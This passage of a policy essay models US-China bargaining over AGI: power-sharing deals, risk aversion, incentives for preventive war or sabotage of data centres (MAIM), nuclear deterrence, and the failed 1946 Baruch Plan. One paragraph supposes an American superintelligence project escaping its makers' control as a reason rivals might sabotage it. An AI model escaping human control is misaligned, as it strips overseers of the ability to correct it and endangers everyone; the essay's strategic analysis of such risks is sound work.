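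But 6,090 and 3,760 add up to only 9,850, which is 150 units less than there is to share. B can offer A 6,150 today and keep 3,850, which leaves both better off than waiting. Forethought concludes from this kind of reasoning that a favourite's interest in holding out need not delay a deal, since the other side can offer it more to sign early.

Waiting does less harm here than the fall in the surplus suggests. If A and B are certain to sign next year, they still divide all 10,000 units and lose only some certainty about the terms. Waiting does much more harm if the race might end before they sign. On the same numbers, if A thinks there is more than about a 4% chance of that happening within the year, it prefers 5,790 units now to waiting, even if B offers nothing extra. The risk that the race ends first seems to be a stronger argument for early deals than the shrinking surplus, which Forethought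 emphasises.

*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the paper, adds that deals made in shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit, while later deals tend to reflect bargaining power. Forethought also thinks a world with two systems would be more open to correction than a world with one. Its main reservation about early deals is that governments could sign away things whose value they do not yet understand.

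### Leaders who ask for more but still sign

Changing Forethought's assumptions often makes the favourite more demanding without making it refuse altogether.

The most questionable assumption is how much governments dislike risk. Caring mostly about orders of magnitude makes sense for resources meant for consumption, since a country that is already a thousand times richer has few needs left to meet, but it makes less sense for military power, which matters relative to a rival's. Forethought uses milder risk aversion in a smaller example, valuing *r* units at √*r*. Applied to the race for 10,000 units, this raises the smallest share that an 80% favourite accepts from 16% to 64%, and both sides accept an even split only when each side's chance of winning is between about 30% and 70%.

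A risk-neutral leader values every unit equally, so the smallest share it will accept roughly equals its chance of winning. An 80% favourite wants 80%. It can still reach a deal with a rival that dislikes risk, because a rival that values each tenfold gain equally would accept 6 of the 10,000 units. If both sides are risk-neutral, their demands add up to 10,001 units, one more than there is to share. They narrowly fail to agree, but a deal becomes possible if racing wastes even a little of the prize. If it wasted 5%, the two sides would have about 5% to bargain over, which is how the bargaining range arises in Fearon's account of war.

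A risk-neutral leader also has no reason to delay a deal. The smallest share it would accept rises and falls in step with its odds of winning, so it expects that minimum to be the same next year as today, but it expects a deal next year to leave less surplus to share.

Domestic opposition works in a similar way, up to a point. A US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Suppose an administration with an 80% chance of winning the race would accept 16% of the total, but the Senate would insist on 60%. The Chinese government would still do better to accept the other 40% than to race. But if voters or officials in both countries insist on more than half, no division can satisfy them all, even though both countries would gain from an even split. The negotiators may also have personal reasons to refuse. A president would suffer the political damage from a concession at once, and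 might leave office before the benefits arrived.

Some domestic pressure in the United States favours a deal. Before the September summit, lawmakers and AI industry leaders urged Trump to pursue a safety framework with Xi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). The newspaper describes Trump's team as divided, with Bessent favouring modest, voluntary guardrails.

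### Leaders who delay or refuse

A leader that is privately optimistic has a reason to wait. The argument that today's terms already reflect an expected rise assumes that both sides make the same forecast. Suppose A has an unreleased model that convinces its officials that A has a 95% chance of winning the race, while B puts A's chance at 60%. Under equal division of the surplus, B would offer A about 5,100 units, which A would reject because it values the race at 6,300. If B knew what A knows, A would get about 8,150, so A expects its terms to improve once B finds out.

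A could show B the model, but this might give away how it works or convince B that it has to attack soon. A verbal claim would prove little because a bluffing government would make the same one. A may also be wrong about its chances. If its true chance is 60%, it has refused 5,100 units for a gamble worth about 250 to it.

If governments dislike risk as much as Forethought assumes, only extreme optimism would rule out every deal. Two such governments that each put their own chance of winning the race at 90% would each need at least 40% of the total, so they could still agree on an even split. Between risk-neutral governments, any mutual overconfidence larger than the losses from racing prevents a deal.

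A leading side that values dominance for its own sake is harder to satisfy. Suppose both governments value sole control, apart from the resources it brings, as much as a further tenfold increase in resources. Winning is then worth 5 instead of 4, and a side with probability *p* of winning values the race at 5*p*. At even odds, each would still accept about 3% of the total. At 80%, the favourite values the race at 4, the same as having all 10,000 units without sole control, so it refuses every deal that shares power. If sole control were worth a thousandfold increase, no power-sharing deal would suit both sides once the favourite's chance of winning was above about 56%.

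A government may want dominance out of distrust rather than vanity, because it thinks half of the world's power is worth little if its rival holds the other half. Even so, such a leader would sign a treaty that makes it dominant but guarantees its rival 1% of the total. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning the race, the treaty turns that chance into a certainty. The rival receives 100 units, ten times what the race is worth to it. The difficulty is holding the leader to the guarantee once it is dominant.

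Finally, a leader may refuse because it expects the other side to cheat. Suppose the deal offers an even split, but if B cheats, B wins the race and A is left with 1 unit. If A has a 50% chance of winning without a deal, it will sign if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 46%. That threshold falls to 13% when A's chance of winning is 80%, and to less than 3% when it is 90%.

B cannot always solve this by offering A a larger share. Even if B promised A all 10,000 units, A would refuse if it thought B was more likely to cheat than A was to lose the race. If A had a 90% chance of winning, it would refuse if it put the chance of cheating above 10%. This holds whatever A's attitude to risk, because signing would give it a lower chance of the same prize.

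The calculation assumes that cheating always works. If B's cheating succeeded only half the time, and A otherwise kept its share, A could tolerate twice as much of it. A leader far enough ahead might also be able to catch up with a rival that cheated. Of these reasons for refusing, the fear of cheating is the only one that better inspections would directly reduce. A leader that wants dominance would refuse to share power even with a rival it could watch perfectly.

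### What American leaders have said

Trump put the case for refusal plainly on 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. He said he would "rather not integrate" with China. His reason, as quoted by CBS News, was "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more and said some people put it at two.

Trump seems to have been talking about openness rather than a binding division of power. A leading country could reasonably refuse to share its technology and still sign a treaty that guaranteed it most of the future gains. Neither government has said that anyone has offered Trump such a treaty, so his words do not show that he would reject one.

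Trump's estimate of the US lead is well above CAISI's eight months, perhaps because he knows about unreleased models or because he was exaggerating. If he believes his own figure and Beijing believes CAISI's, the two governments have the kind of disagreement that leads the side that is ahead to refuse a deal.

Some of Trump's other remarks suggest that he values dominance for its own sake. Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'* reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Shortly afterwards, according to the Russian newspaper MK's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026), he said that the race would have only a winner and a loser. Taken literally, these remarks would rule out sharing power with China once the United States was a strong favourite.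 But politicians often talk about competition this way, and Trump had just agreed to the incident channel.

Bessent has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lead. In May he said that Washington could hold "wholesome discussions" with Beijing "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He doubted that the same talks would be happening if China were as far ahead. His reasoning fits a leading side that expects good terms and sees no need to wait for better ones. But the talks he had in mind were about best practices and keeping AI models away from non-state actors, which would require the United States to give up little.

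Bessent is as committed as Trump to staying ahead. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By November he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release while still competing for supremacy (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He appears to want cooperation wherever it doesn't reduce the American lead.

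A government's actions are better evidence than its speeches, because acting usually means giving something up. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief item from a news aggregator, says that Washington tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit in November. After the summit, Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of these chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A leading country that restricts chip sales is trying to improve its odds, whether it plans to win outright or to negotiate from a stronger position.

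The policy has not been consistent, though. When reporters asked Bessent in May whether Washington had cleared Nvidia's H200 chips for sale to several large Chinese companies, he spoke of "a lot of back and forth". An administration set on gaining a decisive advantage would probably have found that decision easier.

Washington has also accepted one limit, at least in words, by agreeing with Beijing to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), so the agreement is weak evidence of whether either would accept a commitment that the other could enforce.

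### What Chinese leaders have said

Xi's public language is more cooperative. At the White House in September, he called China and the United States "leading nations" in AI and said they had a responsibility to keep it under human control. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that his remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* reports that he also urged the two countries to keep their rivalry within limits and avoid a zero-sum contest. The Daily Jagran reports that he told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and that he promoted open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

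This is roughly what the side with the worse odds would say in Forethought's example, since it gains most from an early deal. A government that wanted to catch up would also say it, because open models and shared research help whoever is behind. The speeches alone are not enough to tell a wish for a settlement from a wish to close the gap. Trump's account of what Xi says in private is more competitive. According to *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi* (Guldogan, 2026), Trump told reporters in May that Xi had described the two countries as "fighting for it", but this is one rival's summary of the other's words.

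In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. A Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the proposal as unfair and as an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). WVIA also reports that Beijing wants AI in 90% of its key industrial sectors by 2030.

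If both sides slowed down equally, the American lead would stay roughly the same. A government that thought it was very likely to lose the race should find this attractive. In Forethought's example, only a side with less than a 25% chance of winning prefers a freeze. Beijing's refusal suggests that it thinks its chances are better than Trump's remarks imply, or that it does not trust American companies to slow down. The spokesperson was also answering an American company whose chief executive wants tighter chip controls on China, and Beijing might respond differently to an offer from Washington that included chips.

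## Whether the side falling behind would attack

Suppose the United States turns down every division of power that China proposes and keeps pulling ahead. China is then the declining power, and it must either live with the shift or try to stop it. In Fearon's model, a declining power attacks when war now is worth more to it than the best peace its rival can offer. For a government watching a rival's AI programme, this comes down to five beliefs:

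1. The shift is coming soon. If it is decades away, the government can try to catch up and keep the option of attacking later.
2. The shift will be large and lasting. An advantage that spies or copied models could erase within a year is not worth a war.
3. The rival will exploit it. A government that trusts its rival to leave it alone has much less reason to attack.
4. An attack would work, meaning that it would stop the rival's programme or set it back by years.
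5. The cost is bearable, including whatever the rival does in return.

A government can lean towards all five and still have no reason to go to war. In the earlier example of a secret programme, a decisive advantage for the rival would cost the declining power 4.5 of the 5 it expects from an equal split. Let *Q* be the chance of that loss if nobody interferes, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it for good, and *c* the cost of attacking. If a failed attack leaves the rival's prospects unchanged, attacking is better than waiting when

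4.5 × *Q* × *s* > *c*.

*Q* is the chance that the shift comes soon, times the chance that it is large and lasting if it comes, times the chance that the rival exploits it. Open war had a cost of 2, so the 44% threshold found earlier now applies to *Q* × *s*. A government that is 80% sure of each of the first four beliefs gets 0.8⁴ = 41% and holds back, while one that is 85% sure gets 52% and attacks. For sabotage at a tenth of the cost, the threshold is only about 4%, so a government that gives each belief a 50% chance (6% in all) would try it.

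### The leader may be likelier to strike

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for RAND, a US policy research institute. They group the relevant beliefs into four variables: the character of the expected shift, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes both invasion and excessive demands from a rival that has become stronger. The declining power fears such demands in Fearon's model.

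In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes research whose main finding is that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, leaders will feel that they have time to catch up. Clark sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments, because officials who learn how powerful AI may become could become more willing to attack.

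Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Both findings remain in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

The finding about monopolies goes against the usual worry that the country behind will attack. A country that has AGI also faces a decline in relative power when it sees a rival about to match it. It knows from its own systems what AGI can do and probably has better means of attack, while a country that is behind has to act on a forecast, against a stronger opponent.

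One American proposal follows the monopolist's logic. A CNAS study by Jacob Stokes recommends that Washington simulate the circumstances in which it would step in to prevent a Chinese AGI, and includes strikes on Chinese data centres among the extreme measures to consider. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes this as a plan for strikes that critics call reckless. The recommendation is milder than that, but Beijing may not read it that way.

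There is some evidence that beliefs about AI affect how willing people are to use force. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants recommended US responses to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave its first owner a lasting edge wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This is only modest evidence about real leaders, because people in an exercise do not face the consequences of war.

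Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems to hold the beliefs that an attack would require yet. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr writes that US officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. He adds that most reports describe Chinese officials as expecting a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that this could change if officials began to see a single, dramatic threshold approaching.

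### The case that sabotage is the default

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect rivals to act well before that. They coined the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a standoff in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. They model it on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without bringing about its own destruction.

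They argue that a rival's superintelligence project is a threat whether or not it goes well, because the rival could dictate terms to everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states therefore have a motive to stop the project, by means ranging from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

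The owner of the project can't do much to protect it. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long, push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and leave the project exposed during construction. They conclude that the AI superpowers are already in a standoff of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), with no need for lengthy treaty negotiations. They think the standoff could postpone superintelligence, and that states would then have reason to accept more transparency to avoid sabotage.

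The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks this down into three claims about a US project in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If it expects this, China will act to stop the project.
- Faced with such action, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

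The five beliefs above do not cover the last claim, which is about the rising power. Even if China were willing to carry out sabotage, the United States could press on, and the result would be escalation.

Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely, but sabotage could still be likely. A state would generally lose less by attempting sabotage than by going to war, so it needs much less confidence to try it. The fear of losing control of AI adds a motive that does not depend on the rival's intentions. A government that trusted Washington completely could still want to stop an American project that it thought would escape its makers' control.

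States already treat data centres as military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already in conflict with the United States, so the bombing is weak evidence about whether a government would start a conflict over AI.

### What an outsider can see and stop

MAIM can deter only if each side knows roughly how far along its rival is. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and even specialists measure its capabilities imprecisely. CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed by about six months over a model that anyone could test. The disagreement would probably be larger for a model its owner was hiding.

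There is also no agreed point at which to act. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment offers absolute dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors list defining thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems" of AI strategy, which need constant management and have no final solution.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had already criticised MAIM in a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They warned that when nobody can tell whether the critical moment has come, each side will study the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm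 the other with a first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides would have a standing policy of striking first.

These objections are stronger against war than against covert sabotage. Poor intelligence is a good reason not to start a war that requires *Q* × *s* to be above 44%, but a much weaker reason not to attempt sabotage, where the threshold is 4% and a vague suspicion may be enough. Deterrence could therefore fail while sabotage continued, with each side interfering in projects that the other regarded as harmless.

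An attack may also achieve little. Mazarr says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A saboteur may not need to hit them all, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage. But the rival's researchers can start again, and the paper lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question.

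Suppose each act of sabotage reduces the declining power's payoff by 0.2 and holds the rival back for one period. If it works every time, the declining power keeps 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 of the stake in each period, worth 3 over the whole future. That matches the value of open war in the earlier example and is well above the 1 that the rising power could offer by handing over the whole stake for a period. If each attempt has only an 80% chance of working, and the rival breaks through after the first failure, the value falls to 0.3/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.07, hardly better than the peaceful offer. Any retaliation would lower it further. So repeated sabotage needs a very high success rate against a rival that learns from each attack.

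*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that MAIM would require AI projects to be secure enough to keep models out of the hands of terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage. Companies have strong reasons to improve their security beyond that point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if companies succeed, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attack alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

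### Whether nuclear weapons protect the loser

The case for attacking depends on how badly the declining power would fare after the shift. Fearon thinks a country with nuclear weapons would fare much better than people assume. He gives his reasons, which he intends to cover superintelligence too, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

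Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the size of armies and economies decided who was safe. Nuclear weapons removed that step. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of the United States' population, and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon argues that, by the same reasoning, an enormous AI-driven economy would not let a country invade a nuclear-armed rival.

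To escape this, the holder of AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both very unlikely. In a disarming strike, thousands of uncertain steps must go right together, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, so even a brilliant system could not estimate its chance of success with much confidence. The target can respond with decoys, random movements and more secure communications. A missile defence faces similar problems, and a determined rival could deliver its weapons in other ways. Fearon makes an exception for AI that can control people's minds, but he thinks nuclear strategy would then be among the lesser worries.

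Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. After the shift, the declining power could therefore still refuse demands that threatened its survival, but it would be less able to resist over smaller matters. Fearon expects that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might be able to seize territory of marginal importance, and he thinks AI could help China disable American forces in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan.

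If the declining power's nuclear weapons secure it 0.3 of the stake in every period after the shift, it loses 1.8 instead of 4.5. Open war at a cost of 2 is then never worthwhile, however sure the government is that the shift is coming.

The argument is persuasive about invasion but less convincing if AI progress is very fast, because dispersing weapons and redesigning communications take years and depend on politics as well as engineering. Rendall and his co-authors are more doubtful in general. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of, and they answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable. Fearon would reply that if superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect against it, and racing to build it would not make sense either.

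Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that a government may attack because it fears its rival is close to a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically infeasible. Fearon doubts that a leader would calmly plan a nuclear attack because of slightly better odds. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

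### Why a government might run the risk anyway

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, but their comparison with the Cuban missile crisis suggests that a power might still run some risk of nuclear war over it. We can use the example above to work out how much risk would be acceptable.

Suppose the declining power regards nuclear war as ten times worse than losing everything in dispute, which gives war a cost of 50. The table shows the minimum *Q* × *s* at which attacking is worthwhile, where *Q* × *s* is the chance that the shift would otherwise happen and that the attack would prevent it.

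| Type of attack | Expected cost | Chance needed if the rival would take everything | Chance needed if nuclear weapons secure 0.3 of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage without retaliation | 0.2 | 4% | 11% |
| Sabotage with a 1% risk of nuclear war | 0.7 | 16% | 39% |
| Conventional war with no nuclear risk | 2.0 | 44% | never worthwhile |
| Sabotage with a 5% risk of nuclear war | 2.7 | 60% | never worthwhile |
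| Sabotage with a 9% risk of nuclear war | 4.7 | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |

A government could accept a 1% risk in this example without being reckless. Whether it would depends mostly on how it judges the danger of escalation, which governments do poorly. Each side might also think that the other would back down. The two could then take several such risks in a row, each of which looked acceptable on its own, and ten separate 1% risks add up to nearly 10%.

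Rivalry over AI may also lead to war through a dispute about something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and his co-authors expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. They add that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had compromised its computer systems, so that both sides expected to win. In a crisis, a leader who feared the long-term shift in power would have one more reason not to back down. A crisis like this seems a more likely path to war than a sudden peacetime attack on data centres.

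The speed of the shift could also matter, and contributors to the RAND volume disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of ambiguity before AGI is the most dangerous phase, because states misjudge each other's progress, and that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the problem because it pushes companies and governments to cut corners. On the reasoning above, Kreps's case depends heavily on the race being transparent, since a fast race that nobody could observe would make the shift seem both sooner and larger.

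### When a threat leads to a deal

A country goes to war to decide who holds power, sabotages a rival to delay it, and makes threats to win concessions. A threat succeeds if the country never has to carry it out. Sabotage is often covert, and covert sabotage is a poor bargaining tool because a victim that does not know who attacked it does not know whose terms to accept. Mueller identifies a similar problem for the defender, which cannot easily deter attacks it cannot trace.

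A threat can make a deal more likely because it makes having no deal worse, which widens the range of terms both sides would accept. This holds only if the threat is believable and signing the deal removes it.

In the earlier race for 10,000 units, governments care about orders of magnitude. Country A has a 95% chance of winning, so it demands at least 63% of the total and turns down an even split. B now threatens to sabotage A's programme unless A signs. Both governments think the attempt would have a 50% chance of bringing the race back to even odds. If B tried, A's chance of winning would be 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%, so A would now accept an even split, or as little as 8% of the total, to avoid the attack.

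But A can also respond by hurrying. Mazarr argues that a state which reaches superintelligence before the attack comes would be able to prevent it, which gives the leader a reason to speed up. Suppose that a crash programme would finish before B could act, but would carry a 10% risk of a disaster that leaves both countries with 1 unit. A's chance of winning is 85%, which A values as much as a sure 25% of the total. A's options, measured by the guaranteed share that would be just as good, are now:

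| What A does | Equivalent guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| Continues at its normal pace and risks sabotage | 8% |
| Starts a crash programme | 25% |
| Signs an even split | 50% |

A signs if B combines the threat with an offer of an even split, but starts the crash programme if B makes the threat alone. In that case, B's chance of winning is still only 5%, and both countries face a new 10% risk of disaster. So B's threat leaves everyone worse off unless B says what A could do to avoid it.

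The offer also has to be credible. If A thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that B will sabotage it after A signs, leaving A with 1 unit, A prefers the crash programme to the even split. If A could hide or protect its programme at no extra risk, its chance of winning would go back to 95%, and it would turn down the even split as before.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want to use the threat of sabotage productively, as leverage to demand inspections. These would help a state tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. They also doubt that treaties will hold without the threat of force behind them. Brundage similarly distinguishes a preventive strike from a threat to enforce agreed standards. A state attacked by a coalition for breaking a well-defined safety rule could have avoided the attack by following the rule, whereas a preventive strike can come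 because no such rule exists. He would use military threats only in extreme cases, after trade restrictions and other penalties, and would combine them with rewards such as early access to the commercial benefits of AI.

That approach needs a rule that both sides understand and a way for each to show that it is following the rule. Without them, a threat against "destabilising" projects could cover almost any large training run, and the leader's safest response might be to hide its work and go faster. Mazarr endorses the view that coercion encourages secrecy and arms racing. In the example, he is right about a threat made without an offer, while Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about a threat made with a credible offer.

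Analysts also disagree about whether data centres should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors favour formal understandings not to fortify them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences to preserve mutual vulnerability. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and AGI Rideout, a strategy published by RAND, relies on similar resilience. Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed and redundant data centres, because a rival would have little reason to launch an attack it expected to fail.

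Supporters of resilience tend to overlook that it weakens the declining power's bargaining position. It makes war less likely by removing that power's ability to do damage, but that ability is also why the leader is willing to share. In the example, once A's programme is safe, A goes back to demanding 63%. Protection also takes time to build, and a declining power that sees it going up may decide this is its last chance to attack.

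Mazarr would pair resilience with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. This seems to favour the leader, because the trailing country would give up its main source of leverage and get little in return. The trailing country would gain more if Burdette and Demelash are right that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly. It would then be the likelier target just as it was about to catch up, and the leader's promise would protect it then, if the leader kept its word.

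## What happened when one side had the bomb first

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. American officials expected the Soviet Union to build one eventually. Because this would shrink the American lead, the United States was the declining power and the Soviet Union the rising one. If the bargaining theory is right, the Soviet Union should have refused to bind itself, and the United States should have been tempted to attack while it could. The Soviet Union did refuse, and some Americans did want to attack, but the US government decided against it. It also decided against attacking China in 1964, when China was about to test a bomb.

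### The American offer

In 1944, before the bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt about a post-war arms race, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. In December 1945, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The US State Department then set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which turned to consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory.

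Their report, finished in March 1946, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and be the only body allowed to do dangerous nuclear work. This would make cheating easier to spot. Inspectors wouldn't have to work out what a country intended to do with certain kinds of plant, because having one would already break the rules.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman who had advised two earlier presidents, to present the plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Baruch kept the authority but added punishments that no country could veto. He set out the order of steps in his speech of 14 June 1946, which is reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946):

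1. Governments agree on a treaty and a charter for the authority.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium, takes control of them and of the plants that make bomb material, and gets free access for its staff. The United States releases technical information in stages.
3. Once the controls are working and the penalties are in place, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of the ones it has.

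Baruch gave no dates, and he did not say who would decide that the controls were adequate.

Of the deals described at the start, this one is most like a joint project, and it shows how hard it is to stop a partner from leaving with its share. The authority's plants would have stood on the territory of particular countries. Baruch estimated that a country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but could do it in 12 months if it seized a plant, or less if it had also prepared in secret. He wanted the plants and stockpiles spread around the world, presumably so that no country could seize most of them.

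### The Soviet answer and the vote

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a ban on making or using atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, though only the United States had any. Arrangements for control would follow.

David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, uses Stalin's files to trace the Soviet response to the plan. In October, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that their position was weak because they seemed to oppose verification altogether. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then condemned the plan at the UN as a way to keep the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might soon have atomic bombs too. In November, he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international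 inspection under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed within two days.

At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to *International Control*, a US Energy Department history on OSTI. Since Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further. Talks continued without much hope. A draft directive to Soviet delegates from November 1948, summarised in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, called quotas on atomic production useless without a ban on the weapons. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

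### Why the talks failed

Baruch and Gromyko both proposed a world without atomic weapons, but each wanted the other side to take the first risk. Suppose each government values a world without bombs at 0.5 of the stake per period, an arms race at 0.4 (because the race is expensive and dangerous), and being the only side without bombs at 0.1. If a government thinks its rival will fail to follow with probability *r*, it can expect 0.5 − 0.4*r* from going first, so it prefers the arms race if *r* is above 25%. Both governments could have sincerely wanted a world without bombs and still rejected any plan in which they went first.

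Historians and AI policy researchers give several explanations for the failure, which are easier to judge separately.

One explanation for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is that its terms were unfair. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons AI researchers have drawn from this history, cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Even after giving up its bombs, the United States would have kept scientists who had built them, while the Soviet Union would have stopped before learning how. At the time, the plan's ban on vetoes attracted more criticism, and Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling it unrealistic. The ban probably mattered less than the order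 of the plan's steps, because punishing a great power for building a bomb could easily mean war, and other great powers would decide for themselves whether to fight, with or without a veto.

A second explanation is that the Soviet Union would have refused any terms that left it without a bomb. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, days before the vote. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either. This is one diplomat's recollection, but it fits Forethought's example, in which a side with a fair chance of winning rejects a freeze. Stalin had good reason to think he could catch up.

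Inspection was a third obstacle to agreement. Foreign staff travelling freely around the Soviet Union would have learned where its most important plants were, which would have helped American bombers find them. Molotov's proposal in November suggests that Stalin would have accepted some inspection, but he risked little by offering it, because the inspectors would have answered to the Security Council, where he had a veto. Nobody tested the offer, so it is hard to say how much inspection he would have allowed.

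The last explanation is that the two governments trusted each other too little for any plan to work. Zaidi and Dafoe describe conflicting interests around the world and mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946, they write, the US administration had given up any hope it had for international control. The United States was demobilising its armies and saw the bomb as a way to counter Soviet troops in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. That seems right, although they acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

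Accounts differ on when an agreement stopped being possible. *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, a 2026 forum post, puts the end of the window at the Soviet test of 1949. If Gromyko was right about Stalin, the window had closed by August 1945, and the best chance would have been before Hiroshima, when Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet government about the bomb. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have responded differently then.

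### Who wanted to strike first

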